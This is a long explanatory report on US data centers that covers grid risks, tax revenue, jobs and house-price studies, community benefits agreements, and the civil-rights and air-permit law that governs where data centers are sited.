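In 2024, Bloomberg analyzed readings from home sensors made by Whisker Labs. More than three-quarters of the most distorted readings came from within 50 miles (80 kilometers) of significant data center activity. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly four in ten Americans live within five miles of a data center. Some utilities also disputed the readings. Measuring the same neighborhood lines before and after a data center opens would be more convincing.

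The evidence of a risk to the wider grid is stronger. In July 2024, a fault on a Northern Virginia power line caused brief drops in voltage. About 60 data centers switched to backup power at almost the same time, which removed roughly 1,500 MW of demand. The grid suddenly had too much power, and voltage rose until operators brought it down. No homes lost electricity, but a larger drop in demand could damage equipment or cause outages. In July 2026, FERC set deadlines for data center reliability standards, according to *PJM capacity auction results compound ‘alarm bells’* (Howland, 2026).

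A shortage of power plants also raises the risk of blackouts. PJM aims for enough capacity that supply should fall short only about once in ten years. Its last two auctions missed that target, although PJM expects a reserve of 14.7% in 2028/29 and says blackouts are not inevitable. Energy Central reports that during an unexpected heat wave in May 2026, the Department of Energy allowed PJM to cut power to data centers and other large users. Such orders protect household supply but can increase diesel exhaust near the data centers.

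## What does the host community get in return?

Tax revenue is usually a data center's largest benefit to its host community. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centers provide almost half of all local taxes, which has helped the county cut its tax rate on homes by more than a third. Data centers create few permanent jobs for the money invested, and economists disagree about how much the rest of the local economy gains. Little of the tax money reaches people outside the host county who breathe the exhaust or pay higher electric bills.

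### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

A typical data center employs about 1,700 local workers during construction but only about 150 afterward, according to a 2017 report for the US Chamber of Commerce that NCRC cites. Gault reports that community leaders expect Meta's $50 billion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, to create 1,000 permanent jobs, or one for every $50 million. Eagle Rock promised about 450 jobs at a 1,000 MW campus in Colleton County, South Carolina.

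Local residents don't necessarily get these jobs. The economist Greg Wright says data center operators often bring in specialists from elsewhere, especially in rural areas. "They're not hiring the local electricians to run them," he said in Straight Arrow News' *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*. NCRC says many of the jobs that do go to local people are contract work in security, maintenance and cleaning.

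Industry groups report much larger numbers. The Loudoun Chamber's *Talking Points* credits data centers with 22,883 jobs in the county in 2021, but only 4,000 of those jobs were directly with data centers. Another 6,686 were in construction, and the industry "supported" the remaining 12,197.

Estimates of supported jobs usually come from an input-output model. The model starts with a data center's spending, then adds jobs at its suppliers and at the shops and services where data center and supplier employees spend their pay. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid note that such models estimate gross effects. The models don't subtract the jobs that the same workers and land would have supported without the data center.

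### What happens to the local economy

Companies tend to build data centers in places that are already growing, so simply comparing those places with other counties would overstate the growth that data centers cause. To avoid this, Alvarez and colleagues used the same predictions of data center growth as in their work on electricity prices. Economists call the method shift-share because it multiplies a county's older characteristics (the "share") by the industry's growth abroad (the "shift").

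Suppose one county's share is twice another's. If the first county's data center revenue grows by 40 percentage points more than the second's, and its employment by 2 points more, the method attributes the extra job growth to the extra revenue growth.

In the May 2026 version of the paper, an increase of one unit in the logarithm of data center revenue (about 2.7 times as much revenue, where a county already has a substantial amount) had these effects between 1995 and 2020:

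- Total employment rose by 3.9%, and the number of businesses by 6.2%.
- Employment in data processing rose by about 29%.
- House prices rose by 17.7% of their 1995 level, which is about 8% of the average price in 2020.
- Total wages and the number of tax returns both rose by about 5.9%, so wages per return hardly changed.

Construction employment rose much more in the comparisons ending in 2005 and 2010 than in those ending in 2015 and 2020, which is consistent with most of the work ending when the buildings opened.

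The foreign growth figures do less to solve the problem than they seem to, because each comparison uses the same figures for every county. Doubling them would double every county's prediction and leave the result unchanged. The estimates therefore depend entirely on the shares. One of these shares, the 1980 urban college population, is highest in large university cities, which have gained jobs and expensive housing for many reasons besides data centers.

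When the researchers compared only counties in the same state, the effect on total employment fell to 2.6%, which could be due to chance, and the effect on construction almost disappeared. The increases in data processing jobs, businesses and house prices remained. In a revised version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced the old shares with measures of where terrain made fiber routes cheap to build and where data centers could connect to them. The new prediction is not systematically related to how counties were doing before the data center expansion, which makes it more convincing. They still find gains in jobs, businesses and house prices.

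*Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) tracks counties before and after their first data center opened and compares them with similar counties that had none. Dany Bahar and Greg Wright compared places where companies built data centers with places where companies announced one but canceled it. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* summarizes their results, which cover about 1,500 facilities and 52 canceled projects.

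| Study | Employment | Wages | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez and colleagues, per unit of growth | 3.9% higher | No clear change per tax return | About 8% higher |
| Yue and Zeng, long-term effect | 3.5% higher | 5% higher | – |
| Brookings, typical county | 100–200 more jobs | No change | 2–5% higher |

In a county with 100,000 jobs, a 3.5% increase would be 3,500 jobs, far more than the Brookings estimate. This is probably partly because the Brookings figure is based on data processing and telecommunications, the industries closest to data centers, while the other two studies count all employment. Some counties also attracted several more data centers after the first.

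Even so, 3,500 jobs would be more than 20 for each worker at a data center with 150 employees. An industry-funded study that NCRC cites found about six nationwide for each direct job. Bahar and Wright also found that counties with data centers were already growing faster than others before the data centers arrived. The lower estimate is therefore more plausible for a single site, although the comparison group of 52 canceled projects is small, and some may have failed because the local economy was weakening.

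Higher house prices help owners who sell but hurt renters and people hoping to buy. The increases are averages for a county or labor market, so the homes closest to a noisy site may still have lost value.

### Loudoun County and Richland Parish

Loudoun expects $1.3 billion in data center taxes this year, according to Sowers (2026), in *Virginia pushes back on data centers*. That is about $3,000 per resident. Data centers account for 45% of local taxes and 69% of the year's increase, according to *FY 2027 Budget* (2026), a summary by the Loudoun Coalition, a local civic group.

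Most of a data center's value is in its computers, and Loudoun taxes those at a much higher rate than buildings. Blue Ridge Leader gives the rates as $4.15 per $100 of assessed value for data center equipment and $0.805 for real estate, including homes. The tax on equipment assessed at $100 million is $4.15 million a year, compared with $805,000 for a building of the same value.

Computers lose value quickly, so the revenue depends on companies continuing to replace them. In 2023, the county created a fund to protect itself from swings in this revenue, and its proposed budget for fiscal 2026 would add $47.7 million, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. The Loudoun Coalition expects the construction boom to end and wants the county to slow its spending growth before it does.

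The county's development director, Buddy Rizer, estimates that data centers save the average homeowner $3,531 a year. The tax rate was $1.285 in fiscal 2012 and has since dropped 48 cents, and he applies that drop to an average home value of $735,800 (Rizer, 2025, *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land*). But local governments also lower tax rates when home values rise, since the same rate would bring in more money, so some of the drop might have happened without any data centers.

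Other estimates of the saving range from $1,500 to $5,800. The highest comes from the industry group NetChoice's *Data Centers Help Local Communities* (2026), which assumes that without data centers, Loudoun would keep all its current services and make homeowners pay for them. The real saving depends on how much the county would have spent in that case, which nobody can observe.

Gault reports that sales tax revenue in Richland Parish has risen by 2,000% and that local teachers have received bonuses of $50,000. For a poor rural parish, this is a large and immediate benefit. However, the increase in sales tax during construction probably comes mostly from building materials, equipment and workers' spending, and much of it could end when construction does. The parish's long-term income will depend more on property tax, and on how much of that tax any abatement waives.

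### What the tax breaks cost

An abatement reduces or cancels a company's local property tax for a number of years. A sales tax exemption lets the company buy servers and other equipment tax-free. This matters a great deal because the industry replaces its computers every few years. Virginia's exemption cost an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Brookings. *Data Centers in Texas* (2026), by the environmental group GEAA, estimates the cost of the Texas exemptions at more than $1 billion in 2025 and at least $9 billion from 2025 to 2030.

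The exemption's true cost depends on how much of the investment would have come anyway. In 2019, JLARC concluded that 90% of the investment by companies receiving the exemption would not have happened in Virginia without it, according to SDI Alliance's *Loudon Tax Incentives*. If that is still true, the state loses only about $160 million a year in tax revenue. If only 10% of the investment depends on the exemption, the loss is about $1.44 billion a year.

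Bahar and Wright found that incentives equal only about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centers, and they argue that power, land and fiber determine where companies build them. Both findings could be right. When two states offer similar land and power, a company may choose between them based on a small tax difference, even if tax breaks hardly affect how many data centers are built nationally. Every state then has a reason to offer an exemption, although together the states might collect more if none did. JLARC's estimate also predates the current power shortage, which has probably made taxes less important.

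Local governments have more room to tax data centers than this competition suggests. Prince William County, next to Loudoun, raised its tax rate on computer equipment from $3.70 to $4.15 and still expected investment to grow, according to its *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025). In 2026, Virginia adopted the first statewide tax on data centers' electricity use but kept the sales tax exemption, according to Taylor's *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (2026).

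Tax breaks look like an especially poor way to create jobs. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, estimated in 2016 that they cost about $2 million per job nationally, according to NCRC.

### Do the biggest benefits go to white rural places?

*Redlining in the Age of AI* argues that most of the hyperscale projects with large economic promises go to white rural communities, while communities of color more often get smaller colocation facilities. The evidence supports this better for the benefits promised than for the benefits delivered.

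Yue and Zeng found that long-term employment rose by about 4.1% and wages by 5.5% in metropolitan counties, but hardly at all in less populous ones. Cities have more of the contractors, suppliers and skilled workers that data centers need. A rural county may therefore be promised much more and still see most of the work go to people from elsewhere.

Urban neighborhoods with data centers do not necessarily benefit more. A metropolitan county can have a million residents, and the study does not show that the new jobs go to people who live near the site. Bahar and Wright's results also support part of the researchers' argument. Hyperscale sites brought growth in telecommunications jobs as well as data processing jobs, while colocation sites did not. Incentives equaled 62% of construction investment in colocation counties, so the facilities that bring fewer jobs seem to receive more public money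 for their size.

The evidence on taxes is more mixed. A large campus can transform a small rural county's budget, as Meta's has in Richland Parish, where more than a third of residents are Black. Prince William County, where most residents are people of color, expects $549.7 million from data centers in fiscal 2027, according to Potomac Local. That is about 28% of its general tax revenue, or roughly $1,100 per resident. Augusta's $2 billion project, near a largely Black housing development, is another large investment that doesn't fit the pattern of white rural host communities.

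Northern Virginia has far more data centers than most places, so Prince William does not disprove a national trend. A proper test would compare the taxes each project pays, after abatements, with the race and income of residents of the jurisdiction that collects them.

### The tax stops at the county line

Loudoun's residents bear only about 2% of the estimated health costs from Virginia's backup generators, but their county keeps all of the property tax it collects from data centers. Families in Washington, D.C., and New Jersey help pay for the power that Virginia's data centers need but get none of that revenue. Within Virginia, the whole state gives up revenue through the sales tax exemption, while the property tax goes to the counties that host data centers.

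Power plants can be just as far from the places that benefit. The Roosevelt Institute reports that the Clover coal plant in southern Virginia was due to close in 2025, but that the decision was reversed because of growing demand from data centers. Clover is in Halifax County, where incomes are well below the state average and more than a third of residents are Black. Halifax can tax the plant, but not the computers in Loudoun that use the electricity.

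States can have the same problem as counties. Mississippi authorized the Southaven turbines, though most of the people in the NO2 hotspot live in Tennessee.

Benefits also vary within the host county. A property tax cut of 48 cents per $100 of home value saves the owner of a $1 million home $4,800 a year and the owner of a $300,000 home $1,440. Renters save only if their landlords pass on some of the cut. A family living next to a data center's cooling fans saves no more than a family with a similar house across the county.

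### Community benefits agreements

A community benefits agreement is a contract between a developer and local groups. The developer may promise payments, local hiring or limits on noise, and the groups usually agree to support the project or stop opposing it. Companies also make similar deals directly with local governments, and sometimes they just announce a gift. The type of arrangement matters because, as a rule, only the parties to a contract, or people it was specifically meant to benefit, can enforce it in court.

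In a signed 2021 agreement, Google promised The Dalles, Oregon, $28.5 million in water facilities. The city can enforce that promise, but the tribes worried about the streams the city draws on are not parties to the agreement.

In Ohio, Amazon has committed to paying Marysville's schools more than $15 million a year for 15 years, or at least $225 million in total, according to NetChoice. A fixed amount and schedule are much easier to enforce than a forecast of jobs. But payments to Ohio schools often accompany property tax abatements. If Amazon also received an abatement, the payments may partly replace taxes it would otherwise have paid, and only the amount above those taxes would be a new benefit.

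Some promised benefits also serve the company. *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* (Ren, 2026) describes Amazon's $400 million plan to upgrade public water systems in Louisiana. Residents may get better pipes, but Amazon's data centers there also need the water.

To be enforceable in practice, an agreement needs measurable promises, regular reports and a penalty for breaking the promises. A developer that promises 450 jobs could owe the county a set amount for each job it fails to create. The contract should also bind later owners and the parent company, since developers often work through shell companies with few assets. NCRC found little oversight of this kind in Alabama, where subsidies ranged from about $205,000 to more than $1 million per job. It recommends limiting tax breaks to the construction phase and tying them to conditions such as local hiring.

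Communities may be able to ask for more than they used to. Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long term local prosperity* argues that the rush to build is giving communities more bargaining power, because companies need to reach deals quickly. Based on Cleanview's revenue estimates, a 1,000 MW campus loses at least $800 million for each month it sits idle, more than three times what Marysville's schools are due to receive over 15 years.

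A community has leverage only if it can delay the project. Where zoning already allows a data center, the developer doesn't need the neighbors' approval and has little reason to offer them anything. In the Harvard researchers' data, most residents of the communities that never got a hearing were people of color.

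## What protection does the law give against unequal siting?

US law gives people little protection against unequal siting itself. Federal civil rights law applies only to bodies that receive federal money, and residents who sue under it must prove that officials meant to discriminate. Air permits limit what a facility may emit but seldom depend on who lives nearby or how polluted their air already is. Most data centers need no federal environmental review. Since 2025, the federal government has withdrawn or weakened several protections, while some states and many local governments have adopted new rules for data centers.

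### Civil rights law and the need to prove intent

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. State environmental agencies and many cities and counties get federal grants, so Title VI can apply to an air permit or a zoning vote. It does not apply to a developer that takes no federal money, even if the developer chose the site.

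A policy has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but does unjustified harm to one group more than to others. For decades, federal agencies' Title VI rules prohibited such policies as well as intentional discrimination. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private parties can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination. Residents who could show only an unequal effect had to complain to a federal agency and hope it would act.

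The EPA was slow to act on such complaints, taking 24 years to rule on one from 1992 about a power station in Flint, Michigan. More recently, it found that Black residents of Louisiana's "Cancer Alley" faced high health risks, but it closed the investigation after Republican officials objected, according to *EPA to trim environmental justice rules* (Bogardus, 2026).

Courts can infer intent from indirect evidence, such as departures from normal procedure or officials' own statements. Unequal results also count as evidence, but they are rarely enough to prove intent. The odds ratio of 2.2 for majority-Black neighborhoods summarizes choices by many companies and local boards, so it cannot show what any one board intended. Thakur, the study's coauthor, told Gault that the gap reflects "how embedded race is with all these other factors". That explanation does not involve intent, and Title VI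 gives residents no right to sue over unintended disparities.

### The end of the disparate-impact rules

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as possible. In December, the Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its Title VI rules. One of the deleted provisions had barred recipients of the department's money from choosing sites for facilities in ways that had a discriminatory effect. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the department took no public comments, relying on an exception for rules about grants. The Department of Commerce (2026), the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) and the U.S. Department of Education (2026) have since made similar changes.

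The EPA's rules matter more for data centers because the EPA funds the state agencies that issue air permits. In August 2026, the EPA sent the White House a rule to rescind parts of its nondiscrimination regulations.

The Justice Department argues that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, so agencies cannot use it to ban conduct that the law allows. It also argues that liability for unintended effects pushes officials to make decisions by race, which may violate the Constitution. The legal argument is serious because the Supreme Court, in *Sandoval*, assumed that the disparate-impact rules were valid without deciding so, and said they were in "considerable tension" with its earlier rulings.

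Critics say intent claims miss some cases. Southern Environmental Law Center's *DOJ civil rights protection authority gutted* (2025) cites highways that governments built through Black communities as an example. The Harvard program warns that intent claims may not reach neutral policies whose effects stem from earlier discrimination. A data center on industrial land that a city mapped along racial lines a century ago would be such a case.

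The old standard banned only some unequal outcomes. A complainant had to show that a particular policy caused significant harm and, if the policy had a legitimate goal, that a less discriminatory alternative would achieve it. For a data center, that alternative might have been another site with equal access to power, or cleaner generators on the same site. Under the new rule, data on unequal outcomes can still help prove intent.

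### Air permits judge one source at a time

A facility that could emit more than a set amount of a pollutant, often 100 short tons a year, is a "major" source and must meet stricter permit requirements. A facility below that threshold is a "minor" source and gets a simpler review. An operator can often stay below the threshold by agreeing to limit how many hours its generators run. Oil & Gas Watch's *Under Trump plan, states could slash public participation for many air permits* (2026) notes that data centers' diesel generators, each about the size of a tractor trailer, can be minor sources.

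Regulators generally count sites with different owners separately. Suppose each of the 11 data centers near Discovery Elementary School in Ashburn, Virginia, belonged to a different company and had a permit for 90 tons of NOx a year. Together they could emit 990 tons, almost ten times the threshold, but each would still be a minor source. In deciding each permit, regulators would not have to consider what children would breathe if a regional outage started all 264 generators at once.

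Major-source permits offer more protection, since the company often has to model its emissions together with those of nearby sources. But the modeling tests whether the air would stay within federal limits, not whether the neighborhood is already more polluted than others. Hampton and Nost found that the air near EPA-regulated data centers is often worse than the national median before anyone adds a new source.

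The Roosevelt Institute points out that federal rules also set no time limit on running backup generators in an emergency, when their exhaust is heaviest.

### Less notice, and construction before a permit

Federal rules now require states to publish draft permits for minor sources and accept comments for at least 30 days (Environmental Protection Network, *EPN Comments on Minor NSR Public Participation Requirements*, 2026). In July, EPA proposed a rule that would let each state decide whether to give any notice (*Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements*, 2026). The agency expects to finalize it in 2027.

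EPA spokesperson Carolyn Holran said that the Clean Air Act puts states in charge of these programs and that the proposal would not change emission standards, according to *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark* (Daly, 2026). She said the proposal also covers laundromats and car repair shops. The EPA says the change would "responsibly speed up permitting", Capital B reports. Some states agree that they are best placed to handle public comments, according to S&P Global.

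Opponents reply that many states, particularly in the South and Midwest, require no more notice than federal law does. In Georgia, a federally required notice that regulators posted in November 2025 prompted a local group to investigate the project. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Coalition Urges EPA to Keep Public Participation Requirements for Air Permits* (2026), opponents identified nearly 50 cases in which public input led to stronger permits, for example with more pollution controls. These cases show that comments sometimes reduce pollution, but not how often comments matter, because opponents picked the cases.

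Losing this notice would be worst for people who live where zoning already allows a data center. They may never get a zoning hearing, so the air permit can be their only official warning.

A separate May 2026 proposal for major sources (EPA, 2026) would redefine when construction begins, so that a company could build the parts of a plant that do not emit pollution before it has an air permit. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers*, EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin called this kind of change "commonsense permitting reform". The EPA also argues that many of the rules affecting data centers date from the 1990s, when technology was very different.

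NRDC's *Clean Air Act Rollback Proposal Would Harm People's Health* objects that residents would lose the right to comment before any part of a facility is built. Keri Powell, of the Southern Environmental Law Center, told Truthout that a gas plant could be nearly complete before regulators decided on its permit. Refusing the permit would then waste most of the investment, so the agency would face heavy political pressure to grant it. Her argument is plausible because the plant's location and layout, which determine who breathes the exhaust, would already be fixed.

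### Federal environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects that they build, fund or approve, but not to choose the least harmful option. A data center on private land, with local zoning approval and a state air permit, usually needs no federal decision and therefore no study. Even a new power line may not require a study. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, the Army Corps of Engineers decided that a transmission line for a Google project needed no permit because the work involved no dredging.

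In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to find or create exemptions from environmental review for large data center projects, including the power lines, gas pipelines and turbines that serve them. The order also told agencies to presume that federal funding does not trigger a review if it covers less than half of a project's cost. ABC News reports that the administration wants faster construction because it sees AI as a race with China that the United States must win.

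The order changes little for a typical data center on private land, which the law already didn't cover. It matters more for projects on federal land and pipelines that need federal approval, because people nearby could lose a public account of the expected harm. State reviews can still apply, as California's does to some projects.

### The end of federal environmental justice policy

In 1994, President Clinton ordered federal agencies to identify and address disproportionate harm to minority and low-income communities. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as part of a wider order against diversity programs that he described as illegal discrimination. This ended the agencies' duty under the order but didn't take away any right to sue, because Clinton's order had never given residents one.

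Two weeks later, the EPA took down EJScreen, an online map that combined pollution and population data for small areas. Outside groups soon posted a copy, which residents can still use to see whether a proposed site already has dirty air. But the copy will become less useful as its data age, and regulators have less reason to consult it.

The EPA has also cut back related policies. In July 2026, it planned to rescind a public-records rule from the Biden administration's environmental justice program, according to *Trump EPA to toss environmental justice FOIA rule* (Bogardus, 2026).

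### New Jersey's cumulative-impact law

A cumulative-impact law requires regulators to consider the pollution and other burdens that a community already has. New Jersey passed one of the strongest in 2020, and its detailed rules took effect in 2023. It works in five steps:

1. The state's environmental department checks whether the project is one of eight types of facility, such as a landfill, an incinerator or a major source of air pollution.
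2. It checks whether the site is in an "overburdened community". This is a small census area in which at least 35% of households have low incomes, at least 40% of residents are people of color or members of a state-recognized tribe, or at least 40% of households have limited English.
3. The company writes an impact statement. It uses 26 measures, such as air pollution, traffic and unemployment, to compare the community with places that are not overburdened, and it describes what the project would add.
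4. The company holds a public hearing in the community and responds to comments.
5. The department decides whether the project would create or worsen a disproportionate burden. If so, it must refuse a new facility unless the facility serves a compelling public interest in the community. It can attach conditions to the expansion of an existing facility but cannot refuse it on this ground.

The state does not count economic benefits as a compelling public interest, so a developer could not win an exception by promising jobs or tax revenue.

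Data centers are not among the eight listed types, so the law applies to one only if its generators or turbines make it a major source of air pollution. In New Jersey, that usually means it could emit at least 25 tons of NOx a year. Eslami's figures for Texas imply that a 2.5 MW diesel generator emits about that much in 500 hours, so a site with 20 of them would reach the threshold if each ran for 25 hours a year. Normal testing takes less, so a limit on running hours could keep the site outside the law.

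A campus with 200 such generators would reach 25 tons after running each one for two and a half hours, which is less than most operators need for tests. Equipment that removed 90% of the NOx would raise this to 25 hours. The law therefore gives large campuses a reason to install cleaner engines, even if it never leads the state to refuse a campus. A fleet of gas turbines like the one at Southaven would far exceed the threshold.

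Another weakness of the law is that it applies only if the facility itself would be in an overburdened community. A plant just across the boundary could send its exhaust into one without triggering the law. Studies that look only at host tracts have the same weakness.

New Jersey's law may face a federal challenge. In April 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state laws that use disparate impact, according to the Harvard program. New Jersey's law may be easier to defend because an area can qualify by income or language, without reference to race.

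### Other state and local rules

Most state and local policies still encourage data centers with tax breaks, according to a 2025 We Build Progress report summarized in Mendoza's *A Review of Recent Reports on Data Centers*. The 2025 report also found a patchwork of state rules on matters such as energy efficiency and environmental reporting.

Virginia's 2026 standards for new diesel generators have the best evidence, because equipment that removes up to 90% of NOx reduces exposure wherever the generators are. But the standards don't cover the thousands of older engines already in place.

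Disclosure laws have had mixed success. A 2025 Minnesota law requires developers to consult state water officials before applying for a permit if a data center would use more than 100 million gallons a year. The same year, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill requiring data centers to report their water use. Texas Senate Bill 6 requires disclosures that help the grid operator but give neighbors no information about exhaust or water.

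Limits on siting have come mainly from local governments. In March 2025, Loudoun County, Virginia, stopped allowing new data centers by right, so each now needs a vote by the county board. Projects that already had approval, or had applied early enough, could go ahead under the old rules.

In 2026, Maine's legislature passed an 18-month halt to new data centers so that the state could study the risks, but the governor vetoed it. Local pauses have been easier to adopt. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, list several in North Carolina:

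| Government | Pause |
|---|---|
| Raleigh | 6 months for certain large data centers |
| Durham County | 9 months |
| Orange County | 1 year |
| Charlotte | Extended to as late as October 2027 |

Raleigh's council voted 7–1 for its pause after residents asked how the city would protect working-class neighborhoods. A pause gives a government time to write rules, but it can also send developers to places where residents are less organized. A statewide pause like Maine's would at least prevent that within the state. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) recommends statewide or regional pauses, and a national one until the federal government puts public protections in place.

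### Racial impact statements and special zoning

*Redlining in the Age of AI*, the November 2026 national study, recommends that governments require a racial impact statement before anyone builds a data center. Officials would have to publish who the project would affect before they vote on it. This would address a documented problem, which is that governments have approved data centers without a hearing in many communities with large shares of people of color.

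There is little evidence that such statements change where companies build. Iowa has required similar statements for criminal sentencing bills since 2008, but those bills are very different from zoning decisions. New Jersey's impact statements are a closer model, and they have force because the state must refuse some projects. A statement that officials can ignore would probably do less.

The statement would also need to cover the whole area the project affects. One for Southaven that described only the host county would have greatly understated the Black share of the people affected. If officials rejected a project because of its neighbors' race, the developer could argue that they had discriminated. Officials would be legally safer basing a refusal on pollution and health, and using the racial data to check whether their decisions follow a racial pattern.

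The study also recommends zoning rules specifically for data centers. These could require a minimum distance from homes, or a hearing where a developer can now build by right. Distance reliably reduces noise but does much less to reduce exposure to fine particles, and it is still unclear how often a hearing alone changes the outcome.

A report on Prince George's County, Maryland, by the NAACP and the Center for Engagement, Environmental Justice, and Health recommends larger setbacks near homes and tighter limits in non-industrial zones. The tighter limits could backfire by pushing data centers onto industrial land, where the neighbors often have the most pollution and the least say. The county could avoid this by also requiring hearings and exhaust controls in industrial zones.

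### Monitors and mandatory reporting

Fence-line monitors measure pollution at the edge of a site. They would help in Northern Virginia and at Southaven, where official monitors are too sparse to show what the nearest neighbors breathe.

Oil refineries provide the best test so far of monitoring pollution at a site's boundary. Since 2018, federal rules have required them to measure benzene, a cancer-causing chemical, at their boundaries and to find and fix the source when the yearly average exceeds a limit. The monitors revealed problems that companies' own estimates had missed, but the EPA's inspector general found in 2023 that several refineries kept exceeding the limit. Monitoring works better when regulators enforce the limit. Data centers would also need hourly NO2 readings, because a yearly average could hide a week of generator exhaust, and some monitors should be in downwind neighborhoods.

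Mandatory reporting of water use and air emissions would address secrecy about data such as Google's water use in The Dalles, Oregon, and the hourly emissions of the turbines at Southaven.

Missing data can also distort residents' judgment. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues asked ten people to evaluate environmental claims and a hypothetical data center expansion. One participant could not find figures on freshwater withdrawal and used another water measure, unsure whether it was the right one. The sample is very small, but the same problem could arise at any hearing where the company has not disclosed its water use.

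Publicity seems to have helped persuade Google to change its cooling plans in Chile and Uruguay, although drought and, in Chile, a court ruling also contributed. In The Dalles, Google's water use has continued to grow even though the city now publishes the figures. Reporting would be most useful before a government approves a project, when residents can still ask for a different design. The reports should include water use on the hottest day and the number of hours each generator or turbine may run.
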